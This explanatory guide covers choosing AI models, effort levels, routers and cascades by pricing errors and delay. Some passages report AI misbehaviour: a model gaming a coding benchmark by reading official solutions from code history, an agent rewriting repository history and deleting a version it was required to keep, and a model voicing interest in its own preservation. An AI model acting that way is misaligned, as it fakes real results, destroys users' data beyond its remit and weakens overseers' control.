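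In *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial problems, small and mid-tier models came within two percentage points of the best reasoning models on hard multiple-choice questions. GPT-5-mini, one of the smaller models, cost about a tenth of a cent per answer. By the same calculation, two points are worth $0.20 per answer to an insurer with a price of error of $10, which is 200 times what GPT-5-mini costs. Such an insurer could therefore gain from a more expensive model even on these questions, although the paper concludes that the most expensive models add little there and are worth paying for only on open-ended problems. On those problems, the strongest reasoning models scored about 85% and good models without reasoning about 70%.

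Even inexpensive reasoning is a waste of money if it doesn't improve the result. *The Price of Thought* (2026) had models make trading decisions and measured their financial returns. Low-effort reasoning added only about $0.38 to the cost of a GPT model's run on numerical data, but the study found no reliable gain in returns.

A cheap model can also be the best choice when errors are very expensive, if there is a good way to catch them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves and can be ruined by a single wrong one. The system sampled each move several times and took a vote. With voting, the small non-reasoning model GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models, and using it saved thousands of dollars. Voting worked because the model rarely made the same mistake twice. In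 two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong in both runs. Voting would not help the shop's steady agent, because that agent repeats its mistakes.

### Errors that differ in severity

A single price of error assigns the same cost to every mistake. The shop's $10 averages $34 for a wrongly paid refund and $4 for any other error, so it holds only while one error in five is a wrongly paid refund. If a new model made just as many errors but half of them were wrongly paid refunds, its price of error would be $19. The simplest remedy is to give each kind of error its own price. If wrongly paying a refund costs the shop the full amount, the threshold for approving a refund without review is 60% for a $5 refund and 99.6% for a $500 one.

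*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a test of 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse because they lack information or rest on a false premise. To estimate how harmful an error on each question would be, language models compared questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned these choices into a penalty for each question. A correct answer or justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses the question's penalty, and a needless refusal loses 2 points. A model should therefore answer if its chance of being right is at least (penalty − 2) ÷ (penalty + 1). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 5 points and 86% for a penalty of 20.

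Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%. But Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, and Sol 62%. On the test's main measure, which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), Gemini scored 0.82 and Sol 0.73. Turning on reasoning in four other models raised their accuracy by 7 to 18 points but also made them answer more questions that they should have refused, and their overall scores changed little or fell. Choosing the most capable model by accuracy alone is therefore risky. However, half of the test's questions should be refused, which favours cautious models, and few businesses get that high a share of such requests.

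The penalties are also relative and don't convert into dollars. On 1,500 questions, the language models' ranking of severity correlated at 0.71 with that of 25 human annotators, clear but far from perfect agreement. The ranking of models was fairly stable when the penalty for a needless refusal was between 0.5 and 4 points, but changed noticeably at 8 points and above. A company for which handovers are expensive could therefore choose differently.

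### Uncertain prices and error rates

When a company doesn't know what errors and delay cost it, Zellinger and Thomson recommend a sensitivity table, like the one for the quick and slow models, that shows the best choice at each combination of prices. The same choice is often best over a wide range of values. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used this approach to check a method for detecting mixed-up names in customer queries, assuming that each missed error cost $50. The same detector was the cheapest option when 0.5% to 10% of queries contained an error, and another option was cheaper only at 20%. The paper notes that its costs are assumptions and that an operator should substitute measured ones.

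A company can also assign probabilities to the possible prices. Suppose the shop thinks an error is equally likely to cost $1 or $9, and waiting is free. If it must choose a model now, it should use the average price of $5 and choose the slow model, which has the lower loss at that price, $0.35. If it could find out the price first, it would use the quick model at $1 and the slow one at $9, for an average loss of $0.29. Finding out the price first is worth the difference of $0.06 per request, or $600 a month at 10,000 requests a month. Zellinger and Thomson's formula for uncertain prices assumes the best model is chosen separately for each price, so it gives a loss of $0.29, which is too low for a company that has to commit beforehand.

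Error rates are uncertain too. If the shop measured the 10% and 3% on separate samples of 200 requests each, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 percentage points. If waiting is free, the break-even price would then be between about $1.60 and $8.60, instead of exactly $2.71. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) estimated the value of better information about quality when assigning requests to models. On one benchmark, the better information raised the quality of the results from 0.48 to 0.53, but also raised spending from $3,109 to $4,386 per million requests, because the better choices were more expensive.

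### Rare disasters

Suppose one request in 100,000 makes the assistant pay out a batch of refunds by mistake, costing the shop $100,000. This adds $1 to the expected loss per request, five times the price of the slow model. The formula can account for such an event if the shop knows about it, but a test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it. If the test finds no such errors, the shop can be 95% confident only that their rate is below about 0.3%, and at that rate the expected loss would be $300 per request.

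An average also doesn't show whether losses come steadily or all at once. At 10,000 requests a month, the shop has about a 10% chance each month of losing $100,000 at once. The formula treats this the same as a steady cost of $1 per request, but a small shop might survive the steady cost and go bankrupt from the single loss.

A manager could set hard limits on delay and errors instead of prices. When the limits apply to averages, the two methods can lead to the same choice. If the shop limits its error rate to 5%, it has to choose the slow model, just as it would if waiting were free and the price of an error were above $2.71. Zellinger and Thomson prove that varying the prices reaches every point on the frontier, assuming that every set of prices has matching limits on average delay and error rate. A manager can also work backwards from a proposed limit to the price it implies.

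But a limit on the average error rate prevents disasters no better than a price does, so the shop also needs limits on what the assistant can do, such as requiring staff approval for any refund above $500 and capping its total daily payouts. These limits work even if the shop has misjudged the error rate, for much the same reason that the Princeton researchers kept safety out of their reliability average. They can also be cheap. If 1% of requests are for more than $500, passing them to staff at $2 each adds $0.02 to the average cost of a request.

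### Harm to other people

The price of error is what the deploying company would pay to avoid a mistake, so harm to anyone else counts only if it costs the company money through a lawsuit, a lost customer or a fine. In the medical estimate, only one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the calculation leaves out harm to the other 1,499 patients, however severe.

The refund shop has an even worse incentive, because it keeps the money when it wrongly rejects a claim and the customer gives up. The price of a wrongful refusal therefore falls as more customers give up, and it becomes negative if enough do. The formula would then favour a model that refuses more valid claims.

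Liability can correct this by making the company pay for the harm it causes. Zellinger and Thomson mention that new laws could change malpractice payouts, and therefore the price of error. But liability only works to the extent that people make claims. If one in ten wrongly refused customers sued, the shop would have to pay each of them ten times the lost refund for its expected cost to equal the harm. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

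A company can check whether other people's losses would change its choice by adding them to its own. Suppose half of the customers wrongly refused a refund give up, and the average refund is $34. Wrongly refused customers then lose $17 each on average, and counting that loss raises the shop's average price of error from $10 to $23.60. If waiting costs one cent per second, the slow model is the better choice when the price of error is above $10.57, so counting customers' losses switches the choice from the quick model to the slow one.

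## Setting how long a model thinks and how much it writes

The quick and slow models in the refund shop's comparison could be one model at two effort settings. More effort usually lowers the error rate but costs more and takes longer, so the shop can choose a setting using the same prices for errors and delay that it used to choose a model.

### What extra reasoning costs

A language model produces one token at a time, using everything it has already written as input. Writing out its reasoning before answering lets it keep intermediate results, compare alternatives and correct mistakes. But at $20 per million output tokens and 100 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost $0.20 and take 100 seconds.

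Agents also take more steps at higher effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on mathematics, science, terminal and coding tasks. To isolate the cost of effort, they compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every level. For these tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest level tested, and the number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4 per task. Each call resends the growing conversation, so input accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase. In the study's most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

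A lower effort setting isn't always cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning turned off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

### Budgets, effort levels and adaptive reasoning

The simplest control is a fixed token budget. Alibaba's Qwen3 enforces one by interrupting the reasoning when the budget runs out. This makes the cost predictable, but it may cut the model off just before it reaches the answer. Anthropic stopped supporting fixed budgets with Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*.

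Most commercial models now have named effort levels. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a level as a signal rather than a strict budget, so a model at low effort still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. The names don't stand for fixed amounts. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises customers to retest the levels when changing models.

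Recent models also adjust how much they reason on each request within an effort level. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude may skip reasoning on a request even at max effort, and OpenAI claims that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Sun and colleagues found that this adaptation has limits. Effort levels seemed to scale spending more than cap it, since the same model still spent more at high effort than at low effort on tasks that every level could solve.

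To limit the bill, a customer can cap the total output of a request, including its reasoning. OpenAI warns that a request can reach the cap before any answer appears, and the customer still pays for it. The company recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first; that many output tokens would cost up to $1 per request at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. The cap applies to each request separately, so a long agent task can still become expensive.

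Customers who don't choose a level get the default, which is high for most Claude models but medium for Claude Opus 5.5. A customer who upgrades from Opus 5 without setting a level therefore also moves down one level. If Anthropic compared the two models at their defaults, this may explain part of the 40% saving in running costs that it claims for Opus 5.5. Products can also have their own defaults. For its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic picks a point on the curve relating performance to reasoning and sends that level with each request.

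Changing the level partway through a conversation can be wasteful because it may invalidate the cache. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low meant the provider had to reprocess and store again 3,546 tokens that it could otherwise have reread at the cached rate. Some recent Claude models accept a new level for later messages without invalidating the cache.

The effort setting has little effect on the length of the visible reply in models such as Fable 5.2, so Anthropic recommends asking for shorter replies in the prompt. Such instructions need testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation after the company added word limits to Claude Code's standing instructions in April 2026.

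### Training a model to be brief

A developer can train a model to use fewer tokens by charging for them during reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, trained its Inkling model with a range of effort values and a cost per token. The simplest reward of this kind is:

**reward = outcome − penalty × tokens**

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can either answer after a short attempt or keep reasoning. The table gives its expected reward for an easy problem and a hard one, with penalties per 1,000 tokens.

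| Problem | Tokens | Chance of being right | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty 0.01 | Reward, penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Easy | 5,000 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Hard | 20,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With no penalty, long reasoning gets a higher reward on both problems. A penalty of 0.01 favours a short answer to the easy problem and long reasoning on the hard one, which is what the developer wants. At 0.02, the short attempt gets a higher reward on the hard problem too. A model trained with that penalty would learn to stop early, and its accuracy on hard problems like this one would fall from 50% to 20%. That drop would barely change the average score on a test of mostly easy problems.

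One remedy is to reward short solutions only when they are correct, by multiplying the outcome by (1 − penalty × tokens). At a penalty of 0.02, the long attempt at the hard problem earns 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, and the short one about 0.20, so the model keeps reasoning. But wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so this reward doesn't teach the model to give up sooner on problems it can't solve. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI instead gave each problem its own token budget and penalised only the attempts that exceeded it.

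Developers can also shorten reasoning through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. They might train the new model on the shortest of several correct solutions to each problem. According to Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. A model trained only on short solutions may lack examples of the long reasoning that hard problems need.

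Training for brevity doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) penalized overthinking while training an audio model. The model's best accuracy was 77.1%, using only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Without the penalty, its best accuracy was 76.5%, with much longer reasoning. The 0.6-point gain may be chance, and a task that needs 40 tokens of reasoning is a poor guide to mathematics or coding, where models may use thousands.

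### Accuracy and cost at each level

Each step up in effort often adds less accuracy than the one before. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports this pattern for Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The last column divides each step's extra cost by the extra share of tasks solved.

| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra success |
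|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | – |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | $7 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | $26 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | $258 |

The last column shows how much an error must cost for each step up to break even. If waiting is free, a company whose errors cost $10 each should stop at medium, and max is worth using only if an error costs more than $258. The last two steps add only half a point each, which could easily be due to chance. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the model's successor. Going from high to max added 2.1 points on ARC-AGI-2 and nothing on ARC-AGI-1.

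GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a very different curve on the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and the cost of the whole test in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

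| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Max effort was the cheapest level in both harnesses, probably because a model that works out the rules early needs fewer moves and so uses fewer tokens. In the Standard harness it was also the most accurate. The harness mattered more than the effort level. Low effort in the Provider Adapter beat max effort in the Standard harness by 35 points and cost less, so a company should fix a poor harness before paying for more reasoning.

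ARC-AGI-3 is no longer very useful for measuring how much effort helps the newest models, because GPT-6.2 scores 100% on it and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 99.09%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

A benchmark can also overstate the benefit of higher effort. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed some SWE-Bench Pro tasks by looking up the official solution in the code's history. It read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A company whose tasks have no existing solution to look up would gain less from xhigh than the original benchmark suggests.

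### When more thinking hurts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but fell to about 85% to 90% accuracy as its reasoning grew longer. With irrelevant Python code in the prompt, accuracy fell to around 80%. The reasoning often reached the simple answer, then returned to the distractions.

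The researchers tested the effect of length by asking for more or less reasoning, and by having each model answer five times and ranking the answers by length. In the second test, with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This drop did not appear when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, so R1's long answers may have been long because the model had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4 got worse at greater length in both tests, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

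Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose the problem, so they aren't typical. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning. Some failures were also easy to correct. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led them to rely on plausible but irrelevant details, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Longer reasoning can affect more than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer.

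On more realistic work, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents led by Princeton researchers, found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. The runs compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and at high effort, and o4-mini at low and high effort. Sun and colleagues say that accuracy fell in most runs, but "did not improve" includes ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the runs would fail to improve by chance, so 21 of 36 is better evidence that higher effort doesn't help than that it hurts.

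Newer models benefit more consistently from higher effort settings. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on large companies' data tasks, found that GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Going from high to xhigh added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored lower at high effort than at medium, but the drops were under two points and within the margin of error. Longer reasoning may have hurt Qwen by filling its relatively short context window, which it exhausted in 65 runs.

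Sun and colleagues found that newer models sometimes failed tasks at a higher thinking level that they had solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command-line environment, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. The researchers ran each task only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them. Most of the lost tasks may therefore reflect the ordinary variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

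The cause is clearer in a few cases. In one, an agent had to remove secrets from a code repository. At max effort, GLM-5.2 did more checking than at its lower level, but it also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a version it was required to keep. The lower-effort run passed. Extra effort can give an agent more opportunities to take actions that nobody requested.

ARC Prize lists a Standard harness score of 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6 Astra with effort set to "none", twice its score at low effort. This reversal is unexplained, and it is of little use to customers because OpenAI's interface now rejects the "none" setting for this model. Overall, the newer evidence suggests that extra thinking now rarely reduces performance by much on realistic work, though it still often brings little or no improvement.

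### The slowest answers

According to OpenAI, a model's reasoning can range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the request. At 100 tokens per second, 300 tokens take three seconds and 30,000 take five minutes. An average can hide the slowest requests, so engineers also look at the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of answers arrive.

Suppose the shop's assistant takes 4 seconds on every request at medium effort. At high effort it takes 5 seconds on 99% of requests and 300 seconds on the rest, an average of about 8 seconds. High effort also adds $0.02 in tokens per request and lowers the error rate from 4% to 3%. If an error costs $10 and waiting costs one cent a second, high effort saves $0.10 per request in errors and adds about $0.06 in tokens and waiting, so it looks better.

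But few customers will wait five minutes for an answer. If each customer who leaves costs the shop $15, the slowest 1% of answers add an average of $0.15 per request, which is more than the shop saves from fewer errors. The shop should choose the medium setting, even though high is better on average.

The problem grows when an agent calls the model several times. If each call has an independent 1% chance of being slow, 18% of tasks with 20 calls include at least one slow call. Very long waits were one reason Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium in March 2026, a change it reversed in April after complaints about quality.

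A slow answer can also fail if the software times out before it arrives. ARC Prize has no ARC-AGI-2 score for Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort because so many requests timed out that it could not complete the test. The shop could pass a request to staff if the model hasn't answered within 30 seconds. OpenAI suggests having the model write a short opening message before it reasons further, which makes the wait feel shorter but doesn't speed up the decision.

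### Starting low and trying again

If software can check the result, the shop doesn't have to use the same level for every request. Sun and colleagues tested a method they call naïve laddering, which starts at the lowest reasoning effort and retries at the highest only after a failed check. Its expected cost is:

**cost at low effort + chance that low effort fails × cost at high effort**

This is cheaper than always using high effort if the success rate at low effort is greater than the cost of low effort divided by the cost of high effort. With costs of $0.27 and $1.24, low effort has to succeed on more than 22% of tasks.

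Compared with always using the highest effort level, laddering reduced the median model's costs by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered its cost by 17.4%, but raised costs for four of the eight models. The success-rate comparison favours laddering, which allows a second attempt at failed tasks. Laddering also relied on the benchmark's tests to detect every failure. A refund decision has no such test, and paying staff $2 per review to check the low-effort attempt would cost far more than laddering saves on tokens.

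Laddering can save more when the cost of waiting is included. Sun and colleagues priced the time spent generating tokens at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, laddering then cost 19.5% less than always using xhigh, compared with 4.8% less when counting only the provider's bill. Waiting made up over 80% of the total cost, but this pricing assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

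Letting the model choose its own level from the task description worked less well. It had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random.

### Choosing a level for each type of task

The companies' recommendations are a reasonable place to start. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic suggests low or medium effort for chat, medium for well-specified agent tasks and high for harder or longer ones. OpenAI suggests low for customer support and medium for most agent work. Both advise using xhigh only where the customer's own tests show a benefit, even though they would earn more if customers used it everywhere. The shop can then choose its own levels as follows.

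1. **Group the requests.** Requests belong together if their errors cost about the same and customers can wait about as long. Questions about delivery dates and disputed refunds should be in different groups.
2. **Choose test requests that the model sometimes gets wrong.** *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five levels on two software tasks. Every level got full marks, so the test couldn't show whether effort improves accuracy, though on one task the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.
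3. **Run the same requests at every level in the real harness.** The shop should record errors, total cost and response times, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary. It needs many answers to measure the tail, because a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of the slowest 1%.
4. **Look for skipped steps at low effort.** Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low. For the shop, that could mean a refund without an order lookup.
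5. **Rule out levels that are too slow, then pick the one with the lowest expected loss.** The calculation should use each group's own prices of error and delay.
6. **Try laddering where an automatic check exists.** The cost should include the check and the failed first attempt.
7. **Set the chosen level explicitly and repeat the test for each new model.** Otherwise a new default could change the shop's costs, error rate or resistance to attack without anyone having decided on it.

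## Sending easy requests to cheaper models

Laddering runs the same model at two effort levels. A company can also use two different models, sending easy requests to a cheap one and the rest to an expensive one. A router picks the model before either answers. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and requests on which its confidence is low go to the expensive model.

### How routers and cascades work

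A router handles a request in three steps.

1. A small program reads the request and predicts which models would answer it correctly. Zellinger and Thomson describe this program as typically a language model with fewer than a billion parameters.
2. The program picks the cheapest model that should do the job, or a person if no model is good enough.
3. The chosen model answers.

The company pays for one answer plus the routing step, which usually adds little cost or delay. But the router has to predict a request's difficulty from its wording alone.

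A cascade works in a different order.

1. The cheap model answers every request.
2. The harness gets a confidence score for the answer, for example by asking the model whether the answer is right and reading off the probability of "yes".
3. If the score is above a threshold, the customer gets the answer. If not, a larger model answers the request from scratch.

When a cascade passes a request from the cheap model to a stronger one, the company pays for both answers and the customer waits for both. But the decision to pass it on can use the cheap model's attempt as well as the wording of the request. For example, a refund request may look routine until the cheap model looks up the order and finds two that match.

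### A worked cascade

Suppose the shop's small model costs $0.01 per request, its large model costs $0.20, and the small model sends 30% of requests to the large one. The average cost per request is $0.01 + 0.3 × $0.20, or $0.07. If the small model errs on 5% of the requests it keeps and the large model errs on 8% of the harder ones it receives, the total error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 8%, or 5.9%.

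If the large model handled every request, it would get 4% wrong. The cascade saves $0.13 per request by comparison but raises the error rate by 1.9 percentage points, so it is worth using only if an error costs less than about $6.80 ($0.13 ÷ 0.019).

That figure excludes the cost of waiting. If the small model takes 5 seconds and the large one 60, the cascade takes 23 seconds on average, although customers who need the large model wait 65. If each second of waiting costs one cent, the cascade saves another $0.37 per request, and the break-even price rises to about $26. At the shop's price of $10 per error, including this cost changes the better choice from the large model alone to the cascade.

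A router that divided the requests in the same way would cost $0.067 per request on average, excluding the cost of routing. The cascade costs only $0.003 more because the small model, which it runs on every request, is so cheap. If the small model cost $0.10 per request, the cascade would average $0.16 and the router $0.13. A cascade therefore makes most sense when the two models are far apart in price.

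### Why the confidence signal matters most

The cascade also has to beat the small model alone. Suppose the small model would have been wrong on 25% of the requests it passes on, which makes its overall error rate 11%. The table assigns no dollar cost to waiting, keeps the model costs and the 30% share of requests passed on fixed, and varies only how well the small model's confidence identifies its mistakes.

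| Small model's confidence | Its errors on requests it keeps | Large model's errors on the rest | Total error | Cascade is the best choice if an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 11% | 4% | 8.9% | Never |
| As in the example | 5% | 8% | 5.9% | $1.20 to $6.80 |
| Perfect | 0% | 10% | 3.0% | More than $0.75 |

If the small model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, it passes a random 30% of requests to the large model. The shop could get the same error rate more cheaply by sending a random 30% straight to the large model. If the confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, the cascade makes fewer errors than the large model alone, because the small model is right about some requests that the large model would get wrong.

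Zellinger and Thomson prove a formula that explains these results:

**cascade error = error of a random split + extra errors by the large model − errors avoided by the small model**

In the shop's example, passing on a random 30% of requests gives an error rate of 8.9% and catches 3.3 points of the small model's errors (0.3 × 11%). The cascade also passes on 30% but catches 7.5 points (0.3 × 25%), so it avoids a further 4.2 points of errors. The requests it passes on are harder for the large model too, which adds 1.2 points. The cascade's error rate is therefore 8.9 − 4.2 + 1.2, or 5.9%. The 4.2 and 1.2 are covariances, which measure how strongly the decision to pass on a request is associated with each model's errors.

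Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. Each cascade started with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 405B, which passed some problems on to Qwen3 235B. They chose the thresholds using 250 problems and tested the cascades on another 250. When waiting was free, Qwen3 alone generally did better than the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. That break-even error cost rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 when waiting cost $10 a minute.

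The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It beat Qwen3 alone in most of the cases Zellinger and Thomson considered, even when an error cost $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. They attribute this to Llama 3.1 405B being better at judging whether its own answers were right. A company building a cascade should therefore compare candidates for the first model by their discrimination as well as their accuracy.

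The $0.10 figure is so low partly because all the test problems were hard, and a cascade saves most when many requests are easy. Qwen3 was also cheap for a reasoning model, which left little to save. A cascade that saves one cent per problem but raises the error rate by ten percentage points breaks even when each error costs $0.10.

The exception is also less certain than it looks. When an error costs $10,000, one additional mistake in 250 problems adds $40 to the average loss, far more than any saving on tokens. The Llama 3.1 405B cascade can't have made more mistakes than Qwen3 alone, but replacing a few of the problems could have reversed the result. The same Llama model also graded the answers, which may have made its self-assessment look better. Zellinger and Thomson think this effect was small, because the grader could see the correct answer.

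### When both models are likely to fail

Requests that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for a large one too. In the shop's example, the large model errs on 8% of the requests it receives from the small one, twice its normal rate. If its errors were independent of the small model's confidence, it would err on only 4% of them. The cascade's total error would then be 4.7%, and its break-even price would be about $18.60 instead of $6.80.

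Low confidence in the small model is therefore not enough reason to pass on a request. The large model also has to be sufficiently more likely to get it right:

**gain in the chance of being right × price of error > cost of the large model + cost of the additional wait**

At $10 per error, using the large model is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 2 percentage points when waiting is free, or by more than 8 points when each second of waiting costs a cent. Most requests will pass the 2-point test if the large model is clearly better, so a cascade has little benefit when errors are expensive and nobody is waiting. A foreign-currency refund that neither model can handle fails the test however unsure the small model is, and should go straight to staff.

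Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, built a cascade in which any model can decline a request. Each model except the last has two confidence thresholds. It answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, declines if it is below the lower one, and passes the request to the next model if it is in between. In an ordinary cascade, only the last model can decline, after the company has already paid for every model before it.

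Across six benchmarks, early abstention lowered costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0% on average, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. The combined loss, which weighs errors, cost and abstentions over a range of preferences, fell by only 2.2%. Results varied widely. The loss fell by 24% for a cascade from the smallest to the largest Llama 3 model on a summarisation test, but rose by 12% for two Qwen models on school mathematics. Early abstention helped most when cost mattered a lot and the penalty for abstaining was small.

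Each abstention costs the refund shop $2 for the handover. Suppose errors in the large model's answers to these difficult requests have an expected cost of $0.80 per answer. If the large model would have declined a request anyway, handing it over early saves the $0.20 cost of calling the model. If the model would have answered, handing the request over early wastes $1.00 ($2 − $0.20 − $0.80). The shop therefore saves money only if the large model would have declined more than five in six of the requests handed over early. The small models in the experiment could often identify some of the large model's abstentions accurately, but only a minority of them.

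Early abstention has to be built into the cascade. A company that rents a cascade as a finished service can add a rule for the final answer, but it can't make the small model abstain before the large one runs.

### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the version in ChatGPT was a set of models behind a router. According to Fortune (2025), the set included a main model, a faster mini version and several reasoning models, and the router switched to deeper reasoning when a request needed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a replacement for ChatGPT's confusing list of models.

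GPT-5's router failed on the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that it was down for "a chunk of the day" and that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reports that the router consistently chose weaker models unless users added phrases such as "think harder", though the same fault may have caused this.

OpenAI then adjusted the decision boundary, the point at which the router switches models. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on reasoning manually, and he let Plus subscribers choose the older GPT-4o again. Users had blamed the new model for a fault in the routing, an easy mistake when the product doesn't show which model wrote an answer. The shop should record the model used for each decision, so that it can tell whether errors come from the model or the router.

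ChatGPT sometimes switched models because of usage limits rather than the difficulty of a request. The Decoder reported that it moved Plus subscribers who sent more than 100 messages in three hours to a smaller model until the limit reset. Subscribers could choose the reasoning model themselves for up to 200 messages a week, but GPT-5's automatic switches to it didn't count toward that limit.

The router also gave OpenAI an incentive that a customer paying by the token wouldn't have. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever model answers, so OpenAI saves money on each request it sends to a smaller model, even if the subscriber gets a worse answer.

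### Routing at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft designed a small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to handle up to 90% of tasks in its security system, MDASH. GPT-5.4 handles the rest. Suleyman claimed that the system came first on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, beating Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points at half the cost.

Suleyman's comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from routing, because MDASH and Mythos use different models and different harnesses. A fairer test would compare MDASH with a version that used GPT-5.4 for everything. The 90% is also a design target, and reaching it would not mean a 90% saving. If the hardest tenth of tasks each needed five times as many tokens as the others, running GPT-5.4 on that tenth alone would cost 36% as much as running it on everything. Suleyman gives no error rate for the tasks that the small model handles. This is the most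 important figure for a security system, because a vulnerability that the small model misses may go unnoticed.

Amazon's Alexa+ voice assistant divides requests between Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon says it aims to match each request with the best model while balancing accuracy and speed. In February 2025, CNBC's sources said that Claude was answering most questions, and NBC Miami carried their claim that Amazon's own models handled the tasks that required less reasoning. Amazon called the report false. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* quotes Amazon as saying that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, "including complex requests".

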